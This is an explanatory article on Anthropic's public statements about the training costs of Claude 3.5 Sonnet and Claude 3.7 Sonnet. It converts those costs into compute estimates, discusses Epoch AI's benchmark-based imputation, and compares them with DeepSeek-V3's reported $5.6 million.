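# What Anthropic has said about the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

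## What did Anthropic say the two Sonnet models cost to train?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and program. The American company Anthropic released the first in June 2024 and the second in February 2025. It has given only a rough training cost for each, and both figures became public within about a month of each other in early 2025.

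Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the first figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay on his personal website. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to the essay on 29 January 2025 in a weblog entry with the same title.

The second became public through Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. He published a post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day of its release, which Anthropic dates to 24 February 2025, and later added a note at the top. He wrote that Anthropic had contacted him to say that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, and that the company's later models would be much bigger.

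Some terms are necessary before going further. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform in enormous numbers during training. The final training run is the computation that directly produces a released model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and post-training, in which developers use examples and feedback to turn the result into a usable assistant. It excludes the experiments and failed attempts that came before. Training compute means the total FLOP in a model's final training run. Companies rent computing by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor used for one hour. No processor works at its top speed throughout a training run, and utilization is the share of that peak speed that the run achieves. With these quantities a cost in dollars converts into FLOP in two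 steps:

GPU-hours = cost ÷ price of one GPU-hour

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Anthropic disclosed none of the other quantities for either model: not the price, the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip or the utilization.

### Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei gave the Sonnet figure in an essay defending American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he had also defended publicly a few weeks before. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model called DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 and a second, R1, in January. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, and many people concluded that a Chinese firm had done for that sum what had cost American companies billions. The share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, fell about 17%. The conclusion, if correct, would also have weakened the case for the export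 restrictions. Amodei used the Sonnet figure as one of his rebuttals, replying that the American cost in the comparison was tens of millions of dollars, not billions. He added that DeepSeek's low cost fitted the normal yearly fall in training costs.

A low figure for Sonnet therefore helped his case. That is a reason to treat the number with some care, but not to dismiss it, since Amodei was writing under his own name about a fact he was in a position to know. He also wrote that he could speak only for Anthropic and would not give an exact number. "A few" ten-millions could be $20 million or $60 million.

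He also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet a mid-sized model, which matches its place in Anthropic's range between the small Haiku and the large Opus. He said it was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay, and he denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in the training.

The figure most likely describes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, rather than the updated version that Anthropic announced under the same name on 22 October 2024. Counting back 9 to 12 months from late January 2025 gives late January to late April 2024, which fits the June release and is well before the October one. Amodei also writes in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and this again gives June 2024.

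Amodei's cost figure may therefore exclude whatever Anthropic spent on the October update. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the updated model's knowledge is reliable up to April 2024, the same cutoff as the original's. This suggests that Anthropic kept the pretrained model and gave it more post-training, which would usually be the cheaper part of training. When Amodei wrote that Sonnet was still ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on many tests, he presumably meant the October version, which was then on sale, but his cost and dates are for the June version.

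### The rumour about Claude 3.5 Opus

The denial of a larger model responded to a story that had been circulating since December. Anthropic had announced a Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but never released it. On 11 December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it performed well, and that the company had kept it for internal use. They wrote that Anthropic had used Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet by generating synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another. They said Anthropic had also used it for reward modelling, in which a model scores candidate answers and training pushes the new model towards those that score well. They did not name a source for this.

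Their explanation was that a large model costs more to run for every user, so selling it makes little sense if a smaller one can acquire most of its ability. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, illustrated this with Anthropic's prices of $75 per million tokens of output for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a token is a short piece of text, roughly a word). Lee also compared the SemiAnalysis account with earlier reporting. Bloomberg had written that the timetable for 3.5 Opus had slipped, and both Bloomberg and The Information had described disappointment at the leading laboratories with recent large training runs. Lee observed that in all of these accounts Anthropic trained the model and then held it back, and that they differed only in the reason given. He suspected that both reasons were true.

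The rumor matters to the cost of Sonnet. If a much more expensive model had written part of Sonnet's training data and graded its answers, a few tens of millions of dollars would cover only the last and cheapest step. Amodei denied that Sonnet's training had in any way "involved a larger or more expensive model", which, taken literally, also excludes the older Claude 3 Opus. He named neither 3.5 Opus nor SemiAnalysis, but The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, took him to mean the unreleased 3.5 Opus.

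Amodei and SemiAnalysis may have been talking about different models. Patel and colleagues made their claim about the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the October update. In the sentence after his denial, Amodei dates Sonnet's training to early 2024, which means the June model. If his denial covers only that model, the SemiAnalysis claim could still be true. But he wrote that he was contradicting rumours, and the published rumour was about the October model, so a denial limited to the June model would not have contradicted it. It seems somewhat more natural to read the denial as covering both models. On either reading, it supports the cost figure for the original version, to which the figure most plausibly applies.

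### Amodei's earlier remark about $100 million

Seven months before the essay, Amodei gave larger figures in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), a podcast interview by the head of the company, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said that a model at that time would cost $100 million, and that some models then in training cost more like a billion. The episode appeared on 26 June 2024, but he recorded it before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, since he told listeners that a new Anthropic model would be out by the time they heard him.

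The two statements are compatible. In the interview, Amodei was talking about the leading models of the day in general and named none. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* applied the $100 million figure to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Amodei had not mentioned in that passage. In an earlier conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten*, he said current models cost around $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three". The lower end of that range is between $33 million and $50 million, which is a few tens of millions. One would expect a mid-sized model to cost close to that.

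Anthropic also made a statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute before the dispute over DeepSeek, so it was not responding to a Chinese competitor's budget. Under its safety policy, Anthropic ran its full set of risk evaluations once a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model it had evaluated in full. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upwards for better methods. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published with the model in June 2024, states that Sonnet did not reach this threshold relative to Claude 3 Opus, the last model evaluated in full. This rules out a very large increase in effective compute over the previous generation. It does not show that Sonnet was cheap to train, because Anthropic has not given the cost of Claude 3 Opus either.

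### Anthropic's message to Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less well sourced. In his post, Mollick sorted models into generations by training compute. He used "Gen3" for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over ten times the compute used for GPT-4. He named xAI's Grok 3 as the first Gen3 model and originally put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same class. Anthropic's message led him to remove it and add the note. He must have done so within a week, because Willison (2025) quoted the note on 2 March.

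President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Everything known about the 3.7 figure comes from Mollick. He did not name the person who wrote to him, and he paraphrased the message, so the wording may be his own or Anthropic's. The technology news site TechCrunch asked Anthropic to confirm his account but had received no reply by publication. Mollick's account is probably accurate, because he was correcting himself publicly at the company's request, and Anthropic could easily have asked for a second correction. The part about FLOP gives only an upper limit, placing the model below 10^26 FLOP without indicating how far below.

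Anthropic does not seem to have given a training cost for either model since. In its passage on training, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the data sources and methods but does not mention money or FLOP.

### What "cost to train" could include

Neither statement specifies which costs it includes. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei distinguishes the cost of training one specific model, which is what he takes DeepSeek's $6 million to be, from the much higher cost of research and development as a whole. He compares his Sonnet figure directly with the $6 million, so it presumably also covers a single final training run, without the research and failed attempts before it. Mollick's note has no such context, so one can only assume that Anthropic used the phrase in the same sense a month later.

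The computing cost of even a single run depends on the accounting method. A company may count the market rent for each GPU-hour, the price it actually pays a cloud provider, or a share of the purchase price of chips it owns. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the costs of AI models, used the last method in a study of development costs, spreading the price of the hardware over the chip-hours spent on experiments and training. It then added energy, which came to 2–6% of the total, and the pay of research staff from the first experiments to publication. The choice of method is less obvious than usual for Anthropic because Amazon and Google, which both make AI chips, also back the company and may not charge it the market price for computing. Amodei told Norges Bank Investment Management that Anthropic was working with both companies on those chips.

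Data is another possible item. Companies pay people to write examples and compare a model's answers, which can be a large expense relative to a training cost of this size. Patel and colleagues report that Meta spent $10–20 million on such comparisons for Llama 2, more than it spent on computing. Anthropic lists data labelling services and paid contractors among the data sources for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it spent about as much as Meta, including or omitting this item could change the total by a third or more.

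Anthropic could have pretrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet from scratch or continued from the pretrained model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The knowledge cutoffs give some evidence. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The October update of 3.5 added post-training without moving the cutoff, whereas 3.7 was clearly trained on about seven months of newer text. This agrees with *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a blog post from the release, which describes the model as an upgrade of the underlying Claude model combined with a new ability to reason at length before answering.

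Newer training text does not prove that Anthropic pretrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet from scratch, though. A developer can train an existing model on recent text for much less than a full pretraining run costs, and seven months of text is a small addition to everything written before. The reasoning ability may not have cost much either. Anthropic produced it with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A month before the release, Amodei had written that all companies were still spending little on that stage and that $1 million was enough for huge gains. If he was right, reinforcement learning alone would not account for a few tens of millions of dollars, so either Anthropic paid for substantial new pretraining or the figure includes pretraining it had already paid for with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the second case, adding the two Sonnet figures together would count that pretraining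 twice.

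## How much computing do those costs imply, and what does Epoch AI estimate?

Converting the dollar figures into training compute by the two steps given earlier requires a rental price, a chip speed and a utilization. Anthropic has not disclosed its hardware, so the type of chip has to be assumed. The usual choice is Nvidia's H100. *Estimation*, a page documenting Epoch AI's methods, says the H100 accounts for most of the training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database. The assumption is less safe for Anthropic than for most developers because Anthropic has ties to Amazon and Google.

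An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia reported 41–42% for Nemotron-4 340B, a language model it trained on up to 6,144 H100s. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024, it assumed a general price of about $2 per H100-hour, with a range of $1.50 to $3.

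Suppose, then, that Anthropic spent $30 million at $2 an hour and achieved 40% utilization. The money rents 15 million GPU-hours, or 5.4 × 10^10 seconds. At 40% of its peak speed an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP in each of those seconds, so the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Each dollar buys roughly 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP, and other budgets scale in proportion:

| Cost | GPU-hours at $2 | Training compute at 40% utilization |
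|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $30 million | 15 million | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $90 million | 45 million | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $140 million | 70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last row starts from the threshold in Anthropic's message to Mollick and shows that, under the same assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP model would cost about $140 million, well above a few tens of millions. The dollar figure therefore sets a lower limit on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute than the statement about FLOP does. The FLOP statement also excluded very little at the time. According to both Mollick and Epoch AI's data, the first model above the threshold was Grok 3, which came out only a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

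The table holds price and utilization fixed, but both could easily be different. At $3 an hour and 30% utilization, $20 million buys only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At $1.50 and 50%, $90 million buys about 1.1 × 10^26, which is slightly over the threshold, so the statement about FLOP does rule out this combination. The highest result is 15 times the lowest. The vagueness of "a few" contributes a factor of 4.5, and the unknown price and utilization contribute a factor of 3.3.

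Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing behind large models, converted Amodei's cost figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet into computing and settled on an estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. His low case assumed $40 million at $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilization, which gives about 10^25 FLOP. His high case assumed $80 million at $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilization, with calculations in 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast. He rounded the high result to 10^26, though these inputs give 1.4 × 10^26. Because he started from Amodei's figure, his estimate provides a second conversion but no new evidence about the cost itself.

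### Benchmark imputation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Epoch AI counts operations directly where it can, without using dollars or chips. An ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta published both quantities for Llama 3.1-405B, which it released a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Claude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for some of their largest models.

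Epoch AI instead inferred the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its test scores, and arrived at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This method, benchmark imputation, relies on the fact that models tend to score higher when their developers use more computing. It has four steps:

1. Collect scores on standard tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
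2. For each test, fit a curve relating score to training compute, using only the models with known compute. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, climbs, and levels off as scores approach their maximum.
3. Read each curve backwards, from the undisclosed model's score to the training compute that would normally produce it.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the tests.

Training methods improve every year, so older models needed more computing than newer ones to reach the same score. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models that performed at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family, since it thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably more efficient than Llama 3.

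To test the method, Epoch AI removed one model of known compute at a time, refitted the curves, and compared the resulting estimate of that model's compute with the true figure. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was within about 15% of the true figure, and the one for Llama 3.1-405B was about a third too low, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest error among the named models was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 times its actual compute.

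The error in the DeepSeek-V2 estimate shows a weakness that could also affect the estimate for Claude. The curves assume a certain level of efficiency, so they overestimate compute when a developer gets unusually good results from each FLOP. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, since the model was newer than the others and probably used less compute than its scores implied. If Anthropic's methods were better than those behind the reference models, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. On the same page, while discussing a later model, Epoch AI says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used around 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the imputed figure near the top of that range.

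At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP implies a cost of about $50 million, which fits Amodei's "a few $10M's". This agreement is informative because the two figures rest on different evidence. Amodei knew what Anthropic had spent, while imputation starts from public test scores and requires no cost data. The figures are only partly independent, however, because Epoch AI quotes Amodei's statement beside its estimate, and its general procedure allows it to combine test scores with whatever else it knows about a developer's resources. The conversion from FLOP to dollars also depends on the assumed chip, price and utilization.

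The check can detect only a large misstatement. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $500 million, the imputed compute would have to be too low by a factor of ten, twice the largest error in the 90% interval. A cost of $150 million would require an error of only a factor of three, well within the interval. The test scores therefore make it unlikely that Amodei was concealing a cost of many hundreds of millions of dollars, but they cannot distinguish $30 million from $100 million.

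### Why the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a check

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It derived the range from Anthropic's remark to Mollick about the cost. Converting the estimate back into dollars gives about $48 million, which agrees with Anthropic's statement because the estimate was based on it, so an error in the statement would produce a corresponding error in the estimate.

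The point estimate seems to add no information about the model beyond the range. The geometric mean of the range (the square root of its two ends multiplied together) is 3.3 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* gives the estimate to one more digit, as 3.35 × 10^25. A geometric mean is a reasonable midpoint for a quantity that could be several times higher or lower, but a poor basis for comparing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure is slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't indicate that Anthropic used less computing for the newer model.

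Epoch AI probably didn't use benchmark imputation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model can reason at length before answering. Epoch AI does not use the method on reasoning models, whose scores partly reflect the computing they use while answering and may relate differently to training compute.

The database nevertheless gives the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a higher confidence rating. *Compute-intensive models* labels it "Likely", which in Epoch's terms means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Speculative", which means within a factor of 31. These standard bands are much wider than the errors in the imputation test. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, explains that a "Likely" estimate may rest on a vague but trustworthy source. Anthropic's remark fits that description, so the higher rating presumably reflects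 trust in Anthropic.

### Two ways to price a training run

Using a $2 rental price is a choice of accounting method. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the Epoch AI cost study mentioned earlier, priced final training runs in two ways.

Their preferred method, described earlier, treats the developer as the owner of the hardware. The study assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as newer chips appear, and a training run bears the part of that loss that falls within its chip-hours:

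hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. For example, a chip worth $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, would add about $1.47 to the cost of each hour of training, before electricity.

The alternative, used for the conversions above, is to multiply the chip-hours by what a cloud provider charged for that chip at the time. This is simpler, but Cottier and colleagues found that it gave costs about twice as high on average. They expected it to overstate what leading developers pay, since these companies usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

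The ownership method gives $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Smart AI Trends (2026), a blog that credits Stanford's AI Index and Epoch AI, gives $78 million and $191 million, respectively. The blog's figures appear to be the cloud-rental estimates, which Cottier and colleagues say first appeared in the AI Index, although the blog describes them as also covering research and development. Both models date from 2023, and in the study their training runs were the most expensive that any company had announced.

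The two methods differ by a factor of about two for GPT-4 and more than six for Gemini Ultra. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips of its own design, which Cottier and colleagues valued partly at their estimated manufacturing cost, far below the price of a comparable Nvidia processor. Anthropic may also pay its backers much less than the public rate for computing. At an effective $1 per H100-hour, $30 million would buy 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, double the amount in the worked example. At that rate, the computing in the imputed estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $25 million.

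In 2024, a few tens of millions of dollars could buy as much computing as GPT-4's training used. Epoch AI estimates that training run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the worked example. OpenAI used A100s, the generation before the H100, and renting them for the run would have cost about $78 million. The same amount of computing on H100s at $2 an hour would cost $30 million. Meanwhile, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs, under the ownership method, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Extending that trend from GPT-4's $40 million gives a cost of about $120 million for the most expensive model of June 2024, close to the $100 million that Amodei gave for leading models at the time.

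### The current entries and the later Claude models

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised either Sonnet estimate. In November 2026 its list of models above 10^25 FLOP still gave 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25, with no dollar estimate for either model. Its page *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports test scores but no cost or compute figure. The database has fields for training cost in 2023 dollars and at cloud prices, according to a field list published by DataHub, a site that redistributes datasets. The dollar amounts for the Claude models below are therefore conversions that assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, not figures published by Epoch AI.

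| Model | Epoch's estimate | Basis | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | test scores | $23 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | test scores | $51 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic's cost remark | $48 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | judgement | $70 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | judgement | $210 million |

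Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less than four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus. Imputed compute is a similar measure, since it also counts better methods as extra computing. The first two rows give a ratio of about 2.2, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement, though with errors of this size the true ratio could easily be double or half that.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after telling Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet 4 used about 1.5 times the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 about 4.5 times. It marks both estimates as speculative, and neither is strong enough to test Anthropic's remark, though only the one for Opus 4 would fit it. Epoch AI reasoned that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reasoned that Opus 4, as the larger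 model, almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower end of that range is only about 1.5 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Opus 4 is the latest Claude model on the list. As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

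## How do the Sonnet figures compare with DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million?

DeepSeek's figure for V3 is easier to check than either of Anthropic's, because DeepSeek published its calculation. In the technical report that accompanied the model, DeepSeek (2024) multiplied the GPU-hours of each training stage by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
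| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing power but slower links between chips. The $2 is a market price that DeepSeek assumed, not a record of what it paid. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so it covers a final training run. During post-training, listed at $10,000, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using examples from one of its R1 models, but the table has no entry for building that model.

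The reported hours can be checked against the size of the model and its training data. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts this at about 23% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. That is low, so the reported hours are, if anything, more than this amount of computing should need. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

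The check depends on the number of tokens, which outsiders cannot confirm. Amodei noted this in a footnote, though he accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument. A commenter in *Artemium's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, worked from the hours instead and assumed 40% utilization, which gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The token count seems the better basis, since DeepSeek reported it and the commenter had to guess the utilization.

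### The cost and compute ratios

Anthropic's and DeepSeek's figures both appear to be the cost of a final training run, so they can be compared directly. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times V3's training compute. The last column below divides the cost ratio by 11 to give Anthropic's implied cost per operation relative to DeepSeek's.

| If Sonnet cost | Ratio to V3's cost | Anthropic's price per FLOP relative to DeepSeek's |
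|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4 | 0.3 |
| $30 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| $45 million | 8 | 0.7 |
| $90 million | 16 | 1.5 |

These ratios are all far smaller than the "billions" in the popular story would imply. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, an article by the consultancy Creative Strategies, is still right that tens of millions of dollars is far more than $5.6 million.

If Epoch AI's estimate is correct, DeepSeek spent less because it used fewer FLOP, not because it paid less for each one. Both companies would have paid the same price per FLOP if Sonnet had cost about $61 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, DeepSeek paid more per FLOP. The estimate is uncertain, however. If Sonnet took only 10^25 FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's looser range, it used three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. At a total cost of $45 million, Anthropic would then have paid over two and a half times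 as much per FLOP as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's computing also doesn't seem to have been especially cheap per operation. Its own numbers work out to about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, slightly less than the 7.1 × 10^17 in the earlier example of an H100 at $2 an hour and 40% utilization.

Two of DeepSeek's techniques help explain this. One is mixture-of-experts, which replaces large blocks of the network with many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts and use 8 of them for each token, plus one more that every token passes through. Each token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the operations it would take if all 671 billion parameters were active. The real reduction is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters on every token would also be more capable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay sceptical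 of high estimates of progress, puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at about twofold, or perhaps threefold for DeepSeek's version. Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's architecture, so Sonnet may use the same technique.

The other technique, 8-bit arithmetic, speeds up each operation. DeepSeek used it for most of the heavy multiplication but kept sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so the gain was less than the theoretical doubling of speed, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. It may not have given DeepSeek an advantage over Anthropic, because leading American laboratories had been training in 8-bit for some time, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*.

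Mixture-of-experts also requires communication between chips, which offsets much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. The experts sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data, and the H800's links are slow. Epoch AI calculated that, without countermeasures, this traffic could have taken longer than the whole 55-day pretraining run. DeepSeek reduced the problem by computing and communicating at the same time, but it had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Each chip ended up performing slightly fewer operations per second than an H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

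### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei did not dispute that V3 was cheaper than Sonnet. He argued that the difference was about what one should expect, in four steps:

1. The cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model 3–4 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was due by about January 2025.
2. V3 is worse than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, which relates ability to training cost. In other words, a model as good as V3 should cost half as much as one as good as Sonnet.
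3. Multiplying the two factors, V3 would be on trend if it cost about 8 times less.
4. V3 is "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

If V3 was no better than on trend, Sonnet cost at most 8 times $5.576 million, or about $45 million. This limit is an inference from Amodei's argument, not a figure he gave. It also assumes that he meant his round numbers fairly precisely. He called the factor of 2 "quite generous" to DeepSeek, and if he privately believed it was 3, the same reasoning would put the limit at $67 million.

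### How well do the premises hold up?

The fourfold trend is Amodei's guess. He started from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI, which found that better algorithms cut training costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, and assumed that progress had since sped up. His figure is also meant to cover better hardware and more efficient use of it. Most published estimates cover only the fall in training compute, so applying them to dollars assumes that the price of each operation stayed the same.

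Those estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives about threefold a year for pretraining, and more if post-training is included. A later Epoch AI survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also describes an experimental study that found only 2.23-fold, although the researchers had to extrapolate from very small models. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold. It tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach a given test score between 2023 and 2025. V3 came out during that period, so the result is an awkward standard for judging whether V3 was unusual.

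Fourfold is thus a reasonable figure, and possibly a low one. Amodei's dates are a clearer problem. A fourfold yearly trend gives a reduction of about 3–4 times over the 9–12 months between Sonnet's training and his essay. But DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, before the essay appeared at the end of January, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between the models at 7–10 months. The trend gives a reduction of 4^(7/12), or 2.2 times, over 7 months and 3.2 times over 10 months. With his factor of 2 for quality, V3 would be on trend if it were 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet, rather than 8 times.

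The factor of 2 is a judgement, and the test scores available at the time do not clearly support it. DeepSeek compared V3 with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 measures, and V3 scored higher on 16 of them. These are some of the results:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 65.0 |
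| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 28.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, percentile) | 51.6 | 20.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 78.3 |

DeepSeek chose the tests and ran them itself. Its use of R1's reasoning examples probably helped V3 most in mathematics and competitive programming. Sonnet's lead on real software problems is consistent with Amodei's statement that it remained much better at practical coding. There is no accepted way to convert such mixed scores into a position on the scaling curve. The comparison also favours Anthropic in one respect, because Amodei's cost figure most likely describes the June version of Sonnet, while DeepSeek tested the improved October version.

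The next table shows how much Sonnet must have cost for V3 to be ahead of the trend under different assumptions.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time between models | V3's quality | On-trend ratio | V3 is ahead if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12 months | 2× worse | 8 | $45 million |
| 4× | 7–10 months | 2× worse | 4.5–6.3 | $25–35 million |
| 4× | 12 months | equal | 4 | $22 million |
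| 4× | 7–10 months | equal | 2.2–3.2 | $13–18 million |
| 2.23× | 7–10 months | 2× worse | 3.2–3.9 | $18–22 million |
| 3× | 7–10 months | 2× worse | 3.8–5.0 | $21–28 million |
| 10× | 7–10 months | 2× worse | 7.7–13.6 | $43–76 million |
| 16× | 7–10 months | 2× worse | 10–20 | $56–112 million |

With only the dates corrected, V3 is slightly ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $40 million, and roughly on it if Sonnet cost $30 million. If the models were also equally good, V3 would be ahead at any cost that fits "a few $10M's". If the trend were tenfold, Amodei's conclusion would hold for most of that range. His claim is therefore plausible, but "at best" is too strong for the evidence he gave.

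Amodei also noted that Sonnet's price to users was about 10 times lower than that of the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, and said that this was a steeper fall than DeepSeek's. This does little to support his case, because it compares a selling price with a training cost. Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, listed V3's selling price at $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, against $3 and $15 for Sonnet. V3, released six months after Sonnet, was thus 11 to 14 times cheaper. Part of the difference may be profit margin, since Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek was selling at cost.

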